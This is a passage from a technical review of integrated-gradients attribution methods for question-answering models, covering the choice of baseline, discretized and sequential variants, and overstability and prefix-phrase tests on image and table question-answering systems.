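The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of two words. In the earlier example, *F* = 0.1 + 0.2*h* + 0.6*hm*, the empty baseline gave "how" 0.5 and "many" 0.3. If the baseline already contains "how", the output rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and "many" gets the whole 0.6. "How" gets nothing because it doesn't change between the baseline and the question.

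Nobody would choose that baseline by accident, but a padding or unknown-word embedding might lie part of the way towards "how". If *h* is 0.25 in the baseline, "how" and "many" each receive an attribution of 0.375. If *h* is 0.5, "many" receives 0.45 and "how" receives 0.25.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself rather than a change in it. The baseline should also contain no signal. For example, someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope until a network gives "elephant" a score of zero, but attributions measured from that picture could reflect the tampering.

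Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, used the near-zero test to argue for mask tokens over padding tokens as the baseline. With 25-token inputs, the model's output was 0.05 for the mask baseline and 0.80 for the padding baseline. With 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12, and with a single token it was 1.36 and 1.40. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't name the model or the task. Some of the outputs are above 1, so they can't be probabilities, but they may be the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If so, a value near zero means little, because adding the same number to every class's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

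In question answering, there may be no baseline with an output near zero, because the context alone can make an answer likely. A high output for an empty question then reflects the model's behavior rather than a flaw in the baseline.

Researchers have also compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the model's output changes. Enguehard removed the top 20% of words from film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the predicted class's probability fell by an average of 0.251 when the scores came from a padding baseline and 0.445 when they came from a mask baseline. For BERT, the average fall was 0.235 with the padding baseline and 0.345 with the mask baseline.

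Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found almost the reverse. They tested zero, mask, padding and average baselines on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The differences were small across four collections of tweets, reviews and stories, but the mask baseline consistently performed worst. They chose the zero vector, partly because it usually produced the lowest model output.

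The two results may differ because of the models, the tasks or the way each study removed words. There is no reason yet to think one baseline is best for every model. It is safer to compute the scores with at least two baselines and distrust any ranking that changes between them.

### When the empty question gives the same answer

If the answer has a probability of 0.7 for both the empty question and the real one, then by completeness the words' scores must add up to zero. The scores may all be near zero, or positive and negative scores may cancel, but either way there is no rise in probability to explain. Mudrakarta and colleagues consider attributions uninformative when the two predictions are the same, so they left out every image question for which emptying the question did not change the model's top answer.

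A model may have used the question even if its answer is the same when the question is empty. For example, a model shown a photograph of a cat might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for an empty question, 0.7 for "Is there a cat?" and 0.1 for "Is there a dog?" The noun clearly matters, but integrated gradients with an empty baseline can't show it. With "Is there a dog?" as the baseline, "cat" would get the full 0.6, although swapping the words without using integrated gradients would show this too.

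The rule also excludes some questions that integrated gradients could explain. If "yes" is the top answer to both the empty question and the real one, but its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the method can still divide that 0.5 increase among the words.

Leaving out cases where the model gives the same answer to the empty question as to the real one skews a study towards questions that the model did use. Suppose this happens in 40 cases out of 100, and a noun has the highest score in 45 of the other 60. A study of only those 60 would report that a noun mattered most for 75% of questions, although a noun was shown to matter most in only 45 of the 100. The model is also most likely to have relied on the context alone in the omitted cases.

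The image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when given empty questions, so the omitted cases probably include a large share of its correct answers. In Neural Programmer, 36.9% of the selected operations were the same as for an empty question, and the researchers' display of attributions sets the scores for those operations to zero. A study that omits cases should at least report how many it omitted and how often the model answered them correctly.

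### Points that correspond to no word

The path raises a separate difficulty. The blends along the straight line generally match no word in the vocabulary, so the model never encountered them in training. The gradients there still exist and completeness still holds, but the model may behave erratically on these blends, and how the attribution is divided among the words would then partly reflect that behavior. The short, steep stretches that Makino and colleagues found along the path may be an example.

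Content words may be more exposed to this problem than function words. Li and colleagues found that BERT's embeddings of rare words are farther from their neighbors, with an average distance to the three nearest words of 0.77 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group. They describe the gaps as "holes" in which meaning may be poorly defined. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) reports the same pattern for words in SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The line to a rarer word like "Sweden" therefore probably ends in emptier space than the line to "the".

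### Discretized integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a route that stays close to real words. For each word of the text, the method works backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. Look up the word's nearest neighbors in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. One rule picks the neighbor that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step, and another picks the neighbor with the most entries already between the word and the baseline.
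3. Adjust any entry of the anchor that is not between the word's value and the baseline's value. If the word is (0.8, 0.4), the baseline is (0, 0) and the anchor is (0.5, 0.6), the 0.6 is out of range. With ten steps, the method changes it to 0.36, a tenth of the way from 0.4 to 0. The adjusted point (0.5, 0.36) joins the route.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the route has the chosen number of points, and then connect it to the baseline.
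5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point, entry by entry, and add up the results.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three collections of film reviews, and reported better results than plain integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. For BERT on the IMDB collection, removing the top 20% of words lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.221 with their method and by 0.107 with plain integrated gradients. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the drops were 0.198 and 0.226 respectively.

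It is less clear that staying near suitable words caused the improvement. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, scoring them with a related measure, the change in log probability, where lower is better. On IMDB with DistilBERT, plain integrated gradients scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the best version of the method −0.878. Random anchors thus gave about 90% of the gain there, and about 65% on another collection, Rotten Tomatoes.

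Sinha Roy and Kundu report that the discretized method takes roughly twice as long as plain integrated gradients for the same number of steps. It also weakens completeness in practice. The exact integral along the route would still have the right total, but adding steps makes the route longer instead of filling it in. Going from 30 to 300 steps reduced the error in the total from 3.4% to 0.7% for plain integrated gradients, but increased it from 4.9% to 11.0% for the discretized method. Three rounds of inserting midpoints between the existing points brought the error down to 1.9%. Because the route isn't straight, the results that single out integrated gradients no longer apply.

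### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard had a different concern. Moving all the words at once can produce a blended sentence whose meaning is far from the original. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves one word at a time:

1. Replace one word with the mask token and keep all the others.
2. Move that word in a straight line from mask to its real embedding, and compute integrated gradients for its entries.
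3. Add up the entries to get the word's score.
4. Do the same for every other word, and then rescale the scores across the text.

Completeness holds for each word separately, so before rescaling, a word's score equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. Two runs of the model give this number without gradients. At the level of words, the method therefore takes more computation than necessary to measure the effect of masking each one. In the "how many" example, it gives 0.8 and 0.6, the same as deletion.

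Enguehard tested the method on the same three models and review collections. The results for BERT, measured by the fall in probability after removing the top 20% of words, were as follows.

| Reviews | Baseline | Plain | Discretized | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| SST2 | mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | padding | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 |
| IMDB | mask | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
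| Rotten Tomatoes | padding | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | mask | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

With a mask baseline, plain integrated gradients beat the discretized method on all three datasets, including with DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Enguehard takes this as evidence that blends far from real words are not a major problem. Plain integrated gradients improved more from changing the baseline than from switching to the discretized path.

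The sequential method's lead is harder to interpret because the test favors it by design. The method scores each word by the effect of masking it alone, and the test removes the words with the highest scores. With a mask baseline, it still did worse than plain integrated gradients for RoBERTa on IMDB and for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes. Aghababaei and colleagues found no general improvement on their RoBERTa model, except that removing the top words had a larger effect in texts of up to ten tokens. Many questions are that short, but the context usually makes the whole input much longer.

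The computing time for sequential integrated gradients grows with the number of words, so a text of 25 words takes 25 times as long as it does with plain integrated gradients. However, Enguehard found that the sequential method with 10 steps per word still beat the plain method given the same computing time. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per short text for the sequential method and 0.45 seconds for the plain one.

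The method does not satisfy completeness for the text as a whole. On SST2 with BERT, its scores missed the correct total by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for plain integrated gradients. Enguehard adds that the method breaks symmetry between words, but the example given doesn't show this, because masking either of two identical, interchangeable words gives the same output, so they get equal scores. Symmetry can still fail for single entries of the word embeddings. Suppose the output is *uvw*, where *u* and *w* belong to one word, *v* belongs to another, and all three go from 0 to 1. Then *u* gets 1/2 and *v* gets 1, even though swapping them never changes the output.

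### Uniform discretized integrated gradients

Sinha Roy and Kundu returned to routes through real words. They observed that the discretized route can wander far from both the word and the baseline, with unevenly spaced points. Their version uses the straight line as a guide:

1. Mark evenly spaced points on the line from the mask embedding to the word.
2. Find the vocabulary words nearest to each point, and choose an anchor with one of Sanyal and Ren's two rules.
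3. Adjust the anchor's entries so that they never move away from the word's values.
4. Insert midpoints, and add up gradient times distance along the route.

On SST2 film reviews, removing the top words lowered DistilBERT's probability by 0.248 with plain integrated gradients and by 0.389 with the new method. For BERT, the falls were 0.237 and 0.293. But the new method started from a mask baseline, and the figures for plain integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the comparison mixes a change of baseline with a change of path. Enguehard's figures for plain integrated gradients with a mask baseline are higher than the new method's, at 0.445 for DistilBERT and 0.345 for BERT.

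Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested question answering, using 950 question-answer pairs and a BERT model trained on SQuAD. They explained the start and end of the answer separately, and masked the top-scoring half of the tokens. This affected the model's output as follows:

| Target | Plain | Discretized | Uniform discretized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of answer | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| End of answer | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.751 |

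The gains over plain integrated gradients are only 0.010 and 0.013, and the older discretized method did slightly worse than the plain one. The new method takes six times as long for the same number of steps. Its scores also miss the correct total by a median of 19% for the start of the answer and 20% for the end, far more than the 5% limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. If the probability rose by 0.80, a 20% error would mean the scores added up to 0.64 or 0.96.

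*Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* uses many random baselines instead of one. Its method works on the model's attention weights and selects the set of scores that does best on a measure the researcher chooses. Because the scores are selected using that measure, a good result on it is not independent evidence for them.

The tests on film reviews are weak evidence about question answering. A single word such as "hideous" can settle whether a review is negative, whereas the answer to a question usually depends on several of its words in combination with the context. The reviews also had no context to hold fixed. The SQuAD test covered the tokens of the passage as well as those of the question, and masking half of them can remove the answer. None of these experiments measured whether a different path gives better scores to question words when the context stays the same.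 Until one does, there is little reason to give up the straight path, whose scores reliably add up to the correct total.

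## Questions about images

In one example, Mudrakarta and colleagues gave Kazemi and Elqursh's image model a photograph of a building and asked, "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The model correctly answered "very". Integrated gradients gave high scores to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". The model still answered "very" when the researchers replaced the low-scoring word "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked, "How fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building?"

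A model that must pick one of 3,000 answers has no good response to a question about speaking bricks, so "very" may be as good as any other. Mudrakarta and colleagues also tried "asymmetrical", which is a fairer test because it reverses the meaning of the question. The model still answered "very", which is a clear case of overstability.

The researchers also ran tests on a whole validation set, because one photograph can't show how common this is. The questions came from VQA 1.0, a collection of 614,163 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 204,721 photographs. Ten people answered each question, and an answer counts as fully correct if at least three of them gave it. The model scored 61.1%, and the best model at the time scored 66.7%. Kazemi and Elqursh note that the model's list of 3,000 answers covers only 92% of the validation answers.

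### Keeping only the top-scoring words

The overstability test measures how few words the model needs:

1. Compute the attributions for each question, and note which word scores highest.
2. Rank all words by how often they come top.
3. Choose a number of words from the head of this ranking, and delete every other word from every question. If the chosen words include "how" and "many" but none of the others, "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" becomes "How many".
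4. Measure the model's accuracy on the shortened questions.
5. Repeat with larger sets of words. Mudrakarta and colleagues went from 0 to 5,305.

The model kept more than 50% of its original accuracy when the only word it could see was "color", but it kept 44.3% with no question at all. In absolute terms, it scored about 27.1% on empty questions, and half of its original accuracy is about 30.6%. If it barely exceeded half, "color" added about 3.5 points. All of that gain must come from questions that contain "color", because the procedure leaves the others empty.

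Accuracy rose almost steadily as the set grew. The first six words were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model uses such words to determine the type of answer, then chooses among the few answers of that type that suit the image. "Color" fits this explanation as well as "how" does, although it is a noun. The ranking counts only the top word in each question, so it misses words that often rank a close second.

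Mudrakarta and colleagues also conclude from the 44.3% that the model relies largely on the image. That doesn't follow, because a model that answered "yes" to every empty question would often be right without using the image. Agrawal and colleagues, however, judged that the question mattered more than the image in two slightly older models, because adding the question to the image changed the answers about 40% more often than adding the image to the question. Both findings could hold for the same model if a few question words have a large effect on the answer and the rest have very little.

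Agrawal and colleagues tested three models on shortened questions. With only the first half of a question, the models gave the same answer as for the whole question in 40% to 49% of cases, and they reached 67% to 74% of their full-question accuracy. On yes/no questions, one model was about as accurate after the first few words as after the full question. But the second half changed the answer in more than half of all cases, so the models' answers often depended on it.

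Mudrakarta and colleagues argue that their overstability test explains this result, because several of the top-scoring words usually open a question. They add that "color" often comes in the middle, where a test that cuts questions short can miss its importance. English questions tend to start with "what" or "how", so cutting from the end can't show whether a word matters because it comes early or because it is a question word. When Agrawal and colleagues dropped all the words of one part of speech, removing question words changed the most answers and removing pronouns changed the fewest. This supports the attributions without using gradients, although the two studies examined different models.

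The image model also depended on some other function words. When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted the stop words on their list, such as "is", "the" and "there", accuracy fell from 61.1% to 52.0%. Some of that loss is reasonable, since "is there", for example, signals a yes/no question.

### Replacing the subject

Nouns often received very low attributions, which suggests that changing them should make little difference. To check this, Mudrakarta and colleagues chose ten nouns that consistently scored low, including "tweet", "childhood" and "copyrights", and substituted each one for the subjects of the questions. For example, "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" On average, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

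With a figure this high, the model probably often ignored the subject. But a person looking at a photograph of a surfer might also answer "surfing" to "What is the tweet doing?", assuming that "tweet" was a mistake. Swapping in another object from the same photograph, such as a dog standing next to the man, would be a more revealing test because the correct answer would often change. The researchers also didn't report results for high-scoring substitute nouns, so it isn't clear how much the low scores of "tweet" and the others mattered.

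### Adding phrases that shouldn't matter

If words such as "many" and "what" have a large influence on the model's answer, then adding a phrase that contains them should often change the answer, even when the phrase doesn't change the question's meaning. In the prefix test, Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three phrases of this kind and put each one in front of the questions. They did the same with three control phrases made from words with low attributions.

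| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | test | 35.5% |
| in not many words | test | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | test | 31.7% |
| all three test phrases | test | 19% |
| answer this | control | 55.7% |
| tell me | control | 51.3% |
| answer this for me | control | 49.8% |
| all three control phrases | control | 46.9% |

The "all three" rows count a question as correct only if the model gets it right with each of the three phrases.

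The controls show that extra words at the start of a question are not all equally damaging. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first caused a drop of 28.6 points and the second a drop of 11.3. Length may still matter, because two of the test phrases are longer than any of the controls. The model as Kazemi and Elqursh describe it processes at most 15 words, so a six-word phrase could cut off the end of a long question.

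The controls also don't show which words in the test phrases caused the damage, because all three controls are commands and none of the test phrases is. Comparing "in not many words" with "in not big words" would have isolated the effect of "many". People might also have found these phrases without attributions, since someone who knew that "how many" calls for a number might have guessed that "many" would be disruptive. The attributions correctly predicted which set of phrases would do more harm, but each set had only three phrases, so this is modest support for the attributions.

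### Photographs taken by blind people

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) applies the same idea to VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Many of the photographs don't show what the question is about, so "unanswerable" is often the correct answer.

Halbe considered VizWiz's training set of about 20,500 questions too small to measure the importance of common words, and therefore computed attributions on another dataset, VQA v2, using Counter, a model similar in structure to Kazemi and Elqursh's. Among words without subject matter, "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently scored high. Halbe built phrases from these words and tested the phrases on two other models. One was Pythia, the winner of the 2018 VizWiz challenge, which was trained on VQA v2 and then on VizWiz. The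 other used Kazemi and Elqursh's design but was trained only on VizWiz.

| Phrase in front | Pythia: accuracy | Pythia: "unanswerable" | Kazemi–Elqursh design: accuracy | Kazemi–Elqursh design: "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53% | 58% | 48.8% | not given |
| answer this for me | 46.3% | 82.7% | 45.9% | 79.8% |
| what is the answer to | 43.5% | 86.1% | 44.7% | 80.6% |
| in not many words | 42.3% | 91.3% | 44.5% | 81.4% |

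Combining "in not many words" with "what is the answer to" lowered Pythia's score to 38.2%, and the model called 97% of the questions unanswerable. With no question, it scored 35.4%. Halbe reports that phrases lowered scores more at the start of a question than at the end. This was true of Pythia, but the other model scored lower with "answer this for me" at the end (43.9%) than at the start (45.9%).

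The phrases lowered accuracy in models for which Halbe had computed no attributions, so the weakness was not specific to one network. But Halbe's evidence that high-scoring words caused the drop is weaker than that in Mudrakarta and colleagues' 2018 study. "Answer this for me" was one of the harmless controls in the 2018 study, where accuracy was 17.3 points higher with it than with "in not many words". In Halbe's test, the difference was only 4 points for Pythia and 1.4 points for the other model. Halbe counted "this" as a high-scoring word and tested no phrases made up only of low-scoring words, so much of the drop may come from adding any unfamiliar phrase.

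For a blind user, "unanswerable" is usually a safer mistake than a confident wrong answer. But the model also gave some confident wrong answers. For example, it answered "1" when "in not many words" came before "what is the color of this fruit?"

Pythia did better on other tests. When Halbe replaced words with low-scoring ones that changed the question's meaning, the answer was usually "unanswerable", which is the right response to a nonsensical question. Removing the less important half of a question's words left accuracy at about 46% and raised the share of "unanswerable" to 72%. Pythia also gave this answer to more than 90% of questions about things not in the photographs, such as "which country's flag is this?" Part of the improvement over the 2018 model may simply come from "unanswerable" being a common answer in the training data. A model that gives this answer whenever a question is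 odd will do well on tests with odd questions, whether or not it has used every word.

### Current models and edited questions

Most current systems that answer questions about images are language models that also accept images and write their own answers. Recent studies have mainly tested these models by editing the question rather than computing attributions, and still find words that should affect the answer but don't.

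Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, ran a large-scale version of the "asymmetrical" test. They asked eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether two things in a photograph had the same color or material, and then whether they had different ones. The two answers should be opposites, but on average the models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of 670 questions. A model that ignored the changed word would have contradicted itself every time, so the word usually had some effect. Most of the models strongly preferred one answer. Qwen3.5-9B was right about 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched.

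The models could interpret "same" and "different" correctly. Wu and Latecki had seven of them describe each object separately, then gave them the two descriptions and the original question without the image. The answers agreed with the descriptions 99.7% of the time. When the image was included and the descriptions conflicted with a model's original answer, the models followed the descriptions only 78.7% of the time. A low attribution for "same" could not have shown whether a model was unable to interpret the word or could interpret it but didn't use it here.

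Something similar happens with questions that assume something false, such as "How spherical are the bricks?" *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 68 of 150 false assumptions while answering the questions, but 138 when asked only to check what the question assumed. The separate check also rejected some valid questions, which lowered accuracy on them by 4.6 points. This study and Wu and Latecki's used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

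*PARC* (2025) finds that models handle simple rephrasings better than changes that alter the expected answer, and *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) describes negated questions as a continuing weakness. But *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that harmless rephrasings also often changed the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A changed answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the edited word.

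In a recent counterpart to the prefix test, *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added random Wikipedia passages after yes/no questions about images. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points on each of four benchmarks, but the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B lost 10.6 points on one of them, MME. On MME, the passage alone changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, and adding a sentence that called the passage "possibly related to the image" raised this to 42.0%. The same sentence made almost no difference for InternVL3-8B, with 7.8% of answers changing without it and 7.9% with it. The changes occurred mostly where a model had been close to undecided, which suggests that a phrase can change many answers without changing any one probability much.

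### Removing the question or the image

Researchers gave the largest models in these recent studies a simpler test by removing the question altogether. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this with a set of Polish questions about images, and GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell from 65.9% to 32.9%. It kept half of its original score, slightly more than the 2018 model did, but this is weak evidence of how the two models use questions because the result depended on the type of answer.

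| Type of question | GPT-5.4, full input | GPT-5.4, no question | Claude Sonnet 5, full input | Claude Sonnet 5, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 56.6% | 0% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Yes/no | 78.7% | 51.0% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.5% | 47.7% | 61.3% | 53.0% |

A model that receives only a photograph has no question to answer, so the zeros are expected. The 2018 model did better on empty questions because it always output a common short answer. The multiple-choice scores are more surprising, because a model got credit only if it chose the correct option in every rotation of the answer order. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the correct option may fit the image better than the others.

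Removing the image instead measures language bias, the tendency to answer from the wording of the question and from typical answers to such questions. This bias was strong in the older models. Agrawal and colleagues looked at 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, one of their models gave the same answer for at least half of the images. Newer results vary widely. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), six openly available models answered only 1% to 9% of a varied set of questions correctly without the images. But *SurgCheck* (2026) reports that a model trained further on questions about surgery kept most of its accuracy without the image. On questions about the surgeon's action, its accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 72.6%.

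The surgical questions probably had more predictable answers, so the model could learn to answer without using the image. Predictability may also explain why a model ignores part of a question. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, notes that models that answer questions tend to underuse the image, while models that control robot arms tend to underuse their instructions. In the robot tests, the scene often made the instruction predictable. Likewise, if nearly every photograph in the training data shows one obvious activity, a model can answer "What is the man doing?" without using the word "man".

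### Integrated gradients on current models

Researchers have also applied integrated gradients to current image models, but mostly for purposes other than finding neglected question words. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used it on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 to find the words and image patches that led to false or unsafe answers. They then used those inputs to work out adjustments to the model's internal activity that made such answers less common. They attributed the difference in log probability between a good answer and a bad one, taking only 5 or 10 steps along the path. That may be enough to find useful inputs, but it is usually too few for the attributions to add up to the correct total.

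Scores for words are harder to interpret when image patches are scored too. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses a baseline that replaces the text with padding and the image with a black one, so its word scores are not comparable with those of Mudrakarta and colleagues, who kept the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds that words such as answer options often score higher than relevant parts of the image when both are scored together, and treats this as a failure to give visual evidence enough credit. A high total score for the text therefore does not establish language bias by itself.

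The most direct recent comparison of integrated gradients with editing the input comes from robot navigation. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) marked the parts of 200 scenes that seemed important for the next move. In four models, 42% to 52% of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked in the top 1% fell in the marked areas, compared with 48% to 66% for a method that blurs parts of the image and measures how the route changes. This favors the blurring method only if the models used the areas that people marked. For the instructions, Makowski and colleagues deleted words or replaced them with opposites. In their examples from one model, "stop", "kitchen" and "doors" were among the words with the most influence on the route, so that model, at least, used words that carry the subject matter.

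## Questions about tables

Sundararajan and colleagues first applied integrated gradients to questions using a network that predicted only the type of answer a question called for: a number, a date, yes or no, or some other text. They trained it on WikiTableQuestions, a collection of 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables, and used the zero vector as the baseline. They hoped the high-scoring words would suggest new rules for systems that sort questions by hand-written rules.

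The scores largely matched rules already in use, such as the one for "how many". They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" calls for a number, and exposed a false cue. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, although the question is yes/no because it opens with "did".

These are single examples, without figures for how often each word scored highly or how often a rule based on it would be right. Perhaps "charles" happened to appear mostly in yes/no questions in the training data. Replacing "charles" with another first name and checking whether the probability of "yes/no" fell would have tested the score directly.

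The baseline also affects which cues stand out. *IG2* (2024) gives an example from TREC, another collection of questions sorted by answer type, in which the question asked for the name of a revolt. Plain integrated gradients gave its highest scores to "what" and "against". A modified method, which follows a different path and starts from real questions of other types, gave "what" a much lower score and usually highlighted "revolt". *IG2* treats this as more accurate because it agrees with hand-written grammar rules, but a network need not follow those rules. When the baseline is a real question, the scores also explain why the network chose this type over another, rather than why it chose this type at all.

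### Neural Programmer, one choice at a time

Neural Programmer makes eight choices for every question, an operation and a column at each of four steps. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* lists 15 operations, including these:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| reset | selects every row |
| select | finds entries that match a phrase in the question |
| max | keeps the row with the largest value in the chosen column |
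| first | keeps only the first of the selected rows |
| previous | moves the selection up by one row |
| count | returns the number of selected rows |
| print | outputs the chosen column's entries in the selected rows |

At each step, the network computes a probability for every operation and every column. In training it uses a weighted mixture of all the operations and columns, but at test time it uses only the most probable operation and column. A small change to a word's embedding therefore usually leaves the final answer unchanged, which gives a gradient of zero. The probabilities do change, and Mudrakarta and colleagues computed a separate set of word scores for each choice of operation or column.

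They display the scores as a grid, with a row for each word and a column for each of the eight choices. A large positive number means that the word favored that choice. The grid has a few more rows because the model also receives information about matches between the question and the table. It adds special tokens to the question to mark these matches and uses numbers called column priors to favor the matching table columns. The baseline is an empty question with these priors set to zero. They set the scores to zero for any choice that the model also makes with an empty question or that does not affect the answer.

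### The gold-medals question

For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", Neural Programmer chose the operations "reset", "previous", "first" and "print (nation)". Suppose the table lists Norway with 16 gold medals, Germany with 12 and Canada with 4, followed by a total row with 32. "Reset" selects all four rows. "Previous" moves the selection up by one, which drops the total row. "First" keeps Norway, and "print" outputs its name.

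The answer is right only because the table lists the nations in order of gold medals. If the order were alphabetical, the same program would output "Canada". It would also fail if there were no total row and the winner were in the last row, since "previous" would remove that row.

With an empty question, the model chose "max" instead of "first" and made the same three other choices of operation. "First" is therefore the only choice with non-zero scores in the grid:

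| Input | Score for "first" |
|---|---|
| which | −0.21 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| the | −0.09 |
| most | −0.62 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| column-match token | −0.10 |
| column-match prior | 1.96 |
| Total | 0.99 |

The scores sum to 0.99, which by completeness is how much the question and its matches raised the probability of "first". Individual scores can be larger than 1 because negative scores offset them.

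Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that "gold" triggers "first". "Gold" is the only word with a positive score, but the column-match prior contributed twice as much (1.96). Some of the prior's contribution probably also comes from "gold", since the word matches a column name, so its own score may understate its effect. Replacing "gold" with "silver" would have changed both the word and the match.

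"Most" has the lowest score of any word. This is a good sign for the model, because "most" should count against "first" and in favor of "max". The model had also picked the "gold" column at that step, which "max" would have used but "first" ignores. If the model had kept the operation it picks for an empty question, the program would have been correct for any order of the nations, as long as the last row was a total.

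### Programs chosen without a question

Mudrakarta and colleagues call the program that the model chooses for an empty question a table-specific default program. The two most common, "reset, reset, max, print" and "reset, previous, max, print", are the defaults for 177 of the 320 tables they list.

They take the 36.9% of operations that match these defaults as evidence that the model relies heavily on the table, but some agreement is unavoidable. Every default program starts with "reset", which also serves as a filler step when a question needs fewer than four steps. The defaults for all but three of the 320 tables end in "print", as did 69.3% of the correct programs in the original Neural Programmer experiments. If that share holds for all questions, the last step alone accounts for about 17 of the 36.9 percentage points.

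The researchers then attributed the default programs to the tables' column names. For "reset, previous, max, print", the names that most often scored highly included "rank", "total", "bronze", "gold", "silver" and "nation". These are columns of medal tables, whose last row is often a total. The model had apparently learned to drop the last row of any such table. It chooses operations from the column names, not the entries, so it sometimes drops a country when the table has no total row.

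Other patterns are harder to interpret. The researchers label the tables associated with "reset, most frequent entry, max, print" as politics, but the high-scoring column names include "opponent", "result", "site" and "attendance", which look more like a list of sports fixtures.

### Deleting and adding words

The overstability test, which keeps only the top-scoring words in every question, gave much the same result as it did for images. The model reached more than half of its final accuracy of 33.5% with only five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a token that marks a match with the table. "Many", "number" and "total" often scored highly for "count", and counts made up 30.7% of the correct answers in the original experiments.

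The model also kept its column priors in this test. If these came from the full question, they contained some information about the deleted words, so the model had more than the five items to work from.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also deleted stop words from the questions that the model had answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy could not have risen, because they left out the questions the model had got wrong, some of which it might have answered correctly without the stop words. Their list of stop words includes "only", which can change a question's meaning. Still, the model lost about 15% of its correct answers, and most of the listed words, such as "the", "was" and "me", rarely decide an answer.

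Their example of the problem is the question "what ethnicity is at the top?" The word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting the word led to a wrong answer. The five-point drop doesn't include cases like this one, because "at" is not on the list of deleted words.

For the next test, the researchers collected the words that often scored highly for each operation. Many were sensible, such as "largest" for "max" and "before" for "previous", but others were irrelevant, such as "many" for "previous" and "not" for "next", "last" and "min". The researchers built four phrases around irrelevant words like these and added each phrase to the start or end of every question. Two control phrases used words with low scores.

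| Phrase | Type | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | test | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | test | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | test | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | test | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer | control | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know | control | 31.2% | 29.5% |

If a question counts as correct only when the model gets it right with every phrase in both positions, accuracy was 3.3% with the test phrases and 27.1% with the controls. This comparison is uneven because the model had eight chances to fail with the test phrases and only four with the controls. With just the first two test phrases, which makes the number of phrases equal, accuracy was 5.6%, so the gap is still large.

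The test phrases are longer than the controls, which may explain part of the difference. But "in not many words" did more damage than "one way or another" in both positions, though both have four words. This supports the attributions, since "many" and "not" were triggers for more operations than "or" was. Every phrase did more damage at the end of a question. The network processes the words in order and uses its final state to choose operations, so the last words may have a stronger effect.

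### Reordering the rows

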